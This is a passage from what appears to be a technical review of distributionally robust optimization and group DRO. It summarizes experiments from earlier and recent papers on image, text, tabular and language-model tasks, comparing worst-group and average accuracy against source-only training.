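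*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that DRO with an incomplete list of groups can do worse than source-only training on an omitted group. Source-only training minimizes the weighted average of the group risks, so any model with a higher average must have higher risk on at least one group. If that group is missing from the list, the robust objective does not limit how much its risk increases.

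To use a Wasserstein ball, the developer must choose its radius. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) also considers a method in which the developer sets a baseline loss instead. Under this method, a distribution's expected loss can exceed the baseline by at most an amount proportional to its distance from the source. The constant of proportionality, called the fragility measure, describes how sensitive the decision is to a shift. Earlier error bounds for Wasserstein DRO assumed no shift between source and target. The new bounds include the shift, so they can show when a robust method may do better on the target than source-only training.

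### Experiments before 2019

Early tests mostly used linear models, or linear classifiers on top of fixed features. In Wen and colleagues' cancer data, source-only training did as well as the alternatives, even though stage 4 patients made up about 90% of the training set and only 37% of the test set. Wen and colleagues attribute the cases where reweighting increased the loss to noise in the data.

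Duchi and Namkoong found clearer gains in digit recognition. They replaced up to 10% of 60,000 handwritten training digits with typed ones, without marking which were typed. They then fit a linear classifier to features from a neural network, using either ordinary training or DRO (k = 2, ρ = 50).

| Typed share of training data | Error on typed digits, source-only | Error on typed digits, DRO |
|---|---|---|
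| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

DRO raised the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 points, leaving it below 1%. Its effect on typed digits varied by digit. When 1% of the training data was typed, DRO lowered the error on typed 9s from 10.7% to 5.8% but left the error on typed 6s at 8.0%. With no typed training data, it raised the error on typed 6s from 35.6% to 38.4%.

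Another experiment used a linear model to predict violent crime rates in 2,118 communities from 122 attributes. As the radius grew, the largest error fell and the median error slowly rose, which matches the theory.

The trade-off disappeared in a test on photographs of 120 dog breeds, with 100 training images per breed. Each classifier made five guesses per photograph. DRO raised the share of photographs with a correct guess from 3% to 17% on the hardest breed and from 28% to 38% overall. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO reduced overfitting, as a penalty on the weights would. The source-only classifier apparently still had a lot of estimation error, so the gain reflects more than protection against a shift.

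### Networks that fit every training point

Large neural networks can often fit every training example exactly, and reweighting the examples then doesn't change which networks fit best. DRO over groups has the same problem, because every group's training loss is already close to zero.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this problem with group DRO, which minimizes the largest average loss over named groups. They used three datasets in which a misleading feature usually goes along with the correct label:

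- Waterbirds has 4,795 composite photographs in which water birds usually appear in front of water. Only 56 show a water bird on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities for predicting hair color. Only 1,387 show blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions.

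With standard settings, source-only training and group DRO both classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly. On new examples from CelebA, both had an average accuracy of about 95% but only 41% on the worst group. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% for source-only training and 66.4% for group DRO. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%, but this was still far below its average of 97.4%.

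Sagawa and colleagues then stopped the networks from fitting every training example. For the image networks, they increased the usual penalty on squared weights by a factor of 1,000 or 10,000. With source-only training, this made accuracy worse for the rarest groups, because the network could no longer fit every example and mostly fit the common ones. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. With the same penalty, group DRO reached 84.6%. The strong penalty forces a trade-off between groups, as a wrong linear model does, and group DRO shifts that trade-off toward the worst-off group. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, but stopping training early did.

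The final comparison also included a simpler method that samples every group equally often. The researchers tuned each method for worst-group accuracy on held-out data. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | Source-only | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0, 63.7 | 95.1, 88.0 | 93.5, 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9, 47.8 | 92.9, 83.3 | 92.9, 88.9 |
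| MultiNLI | 82.8, 66.4 | 81.2, 64.8 | 81.4, 77.7 |

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 41 points while average accuracy fell by 2. Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but reduced worst-group accuracy on the text data, where it overemphasized the rarest group.

For a linear model with squared loss, there is always a fixed set of weights that gives the minimax solution, as in the x² example. Sagawa and colleagues show that such weights may not exist when the loss is not convex, as with neural networks. In their two-point example, the minimax model has a largest loss of 0.6, but every fixed weighting gives a model whose largest loss is 1.

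Small groups are also easier to overfit. In the strongly penalized Waterbirds network, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. To counter this, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is now a tuning constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

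### Recent results on tabular data

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 still find large gains from group-based methods, but their size depends on how the groups are defined. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. They formed six groups by combining three racial categories with the two outcomes. The training data had equal numbers of people at each education level, while the test data kept the natural proportions.

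| Method | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| DRO without groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Group DRO with shifts inside groups | 71.5% | 61.3% |

DRO without groups again did worse than source-only training. The method in the last row lets the adversary move cases within each group as well as change the groups' sizes. It beat group DRO on the worst group by about as much as its own results varied across ten runs.

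Group DRO has a higher mean accuracy in the table, but this mean weights every group equally, even though the groups range from 1% to 64% of the data. A rule that predicts a low income for everyone would have a mean of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of zero, but would be correct for 76% of the people in the dataset. The table therefore does not show how much average accuracy over the whole dataset group DRO loses.

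Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, tested TabPFN-3, a network pretrained on many artificial tables. It predicts a new case by comparing it with labeled examples. Their method uses group DRO to adjust only 0.016% of the network's parameters, which control how much attention each example gets. The method finds groups by clustering the examples within each class, so it does not need group labels. The table again gives mean accuracy over equally weighted groups, followed by worst-group accuracy.

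| Method | Five benchmarks | Income within three US states |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1, 44.7 | 77.9, 63.7 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 72.9, 46.0 | 79.1, 66.1 |
| TabPFN-3 | 73.8, 47.9 | 79.6, 66.8 |
| TabPFN-3, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.9, 48.0 | 79.8, 67.5 |
| TabPFN-3, group DRO | 79.3, 72.6 | 79.2, 71.1 |

On the five benchmarks, the pretrained network did only about 3 points better than the ordinary one for the worst group, while changing the objective added almost 25 points. A more flexible model therefore did not remove the need for a robust objective on these benchmarks, although it did on the small datasets that Wen and colleagues tested.

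Group DRO sometimes lowered worst-group accuracy. In Massachusetts, it reduced TabPFN-3's worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9% and also lowered its mean accuracy. When Kim and colleagues trained on Massachusetts and tested on Michigan, group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 66.4%. One possible reason is that the clusters did not match the groups used for evaluation.

Source-only training was nearly as good as group DRO on two medical datasets in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026). For predicting cardiovascular disease among 17,005 adults in a US health survey, using only the measurements available for everyone, worst-group accuracy was 65.0% with source-only training and 66.5% with group DRO. For heart disease in 920 patients from four hospitals, the figures were 64.4% and 65.9%. Separate models that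 used all of each hospital's measurements reached 74.8%, so the missing measurements mattered much more than the choice of objective.

The same researchers propose minimizing the worst-group regret instead, so that groups with hard-to-predict outcomes do not dominate the fit. This requires an estimate of the best loss each group can achieve. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, a safety margin lowered that estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, so the hospital appeared to have much more room for improvement than it probably did. In a version of the test in which the hospitals shared no measurements, this method had a higher worst-group regret than separate models.

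### Recent results on images and language models

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested group DRO on small image datasets, most with 800 training examples, and found that it raised the average accuracy over groups on most of them. On one artificial dataset, the gain for minority groups came with lower confidence and sometimes lower accuracy for majority groups. In another case, group DRO classified many more minority examples correctly while majority accuracy stayed high. Group DRO took longer to train than the ordinary method, which usually converged well before 300 passes through the data.

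A developer may not need robust training if the goal is reliable uncertainty estimates. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports that adjusting a trained model's thresholds on held-out data improved the worst group's coverage more than robust training did. Coverage is the share of cases in which a set of candidate labels contains the correct one. With a separate threshold for each group, no group was consistently the worst. The group that most often had the lowest coverage did so in 30% to 41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if four groups were equally likely to be worst. This adjustment requires group labels when the model is used, and it can make the label sets larger without making the model more accurate.

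For language models, the groups are often types of training data. *STaR-DRO* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with group DRO on a task with clinical categories. For Llama-3.3-70B, standard group DRO lowered the loss relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which the paper takes as a sign that robust training can help once a model is large enough. A variant that limits the group weights and raises them only for groups with excess loss reduced the loss per group by an average of 34.4% relative to standard group DRO, and nearly every group improved.

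Robust training can also improve average performance by directing effort to more useful examples. In reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, a standard method called GRPO samples problems uniformly and attempts each one the same number of times. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adapts these choices during training to use less computation on problems the model has already mastered. With Qwen3-Base models and about 14,100 training problems, this outperformed GRPO on mathematical benchmarks. The gain came from using limited training better, so it does not contradict the frontier, which assumes that both methods have reached their optimum.

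*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that the worst group, the data source with the highest loss, changes during training, so a comparison with the best fixed solution does not account for these shifts. Methods that track them can slow training, use more memory or require changes to the software that distributes the work across processors. The paper therefore develops a method that uses only the losses in each small batch of training data.
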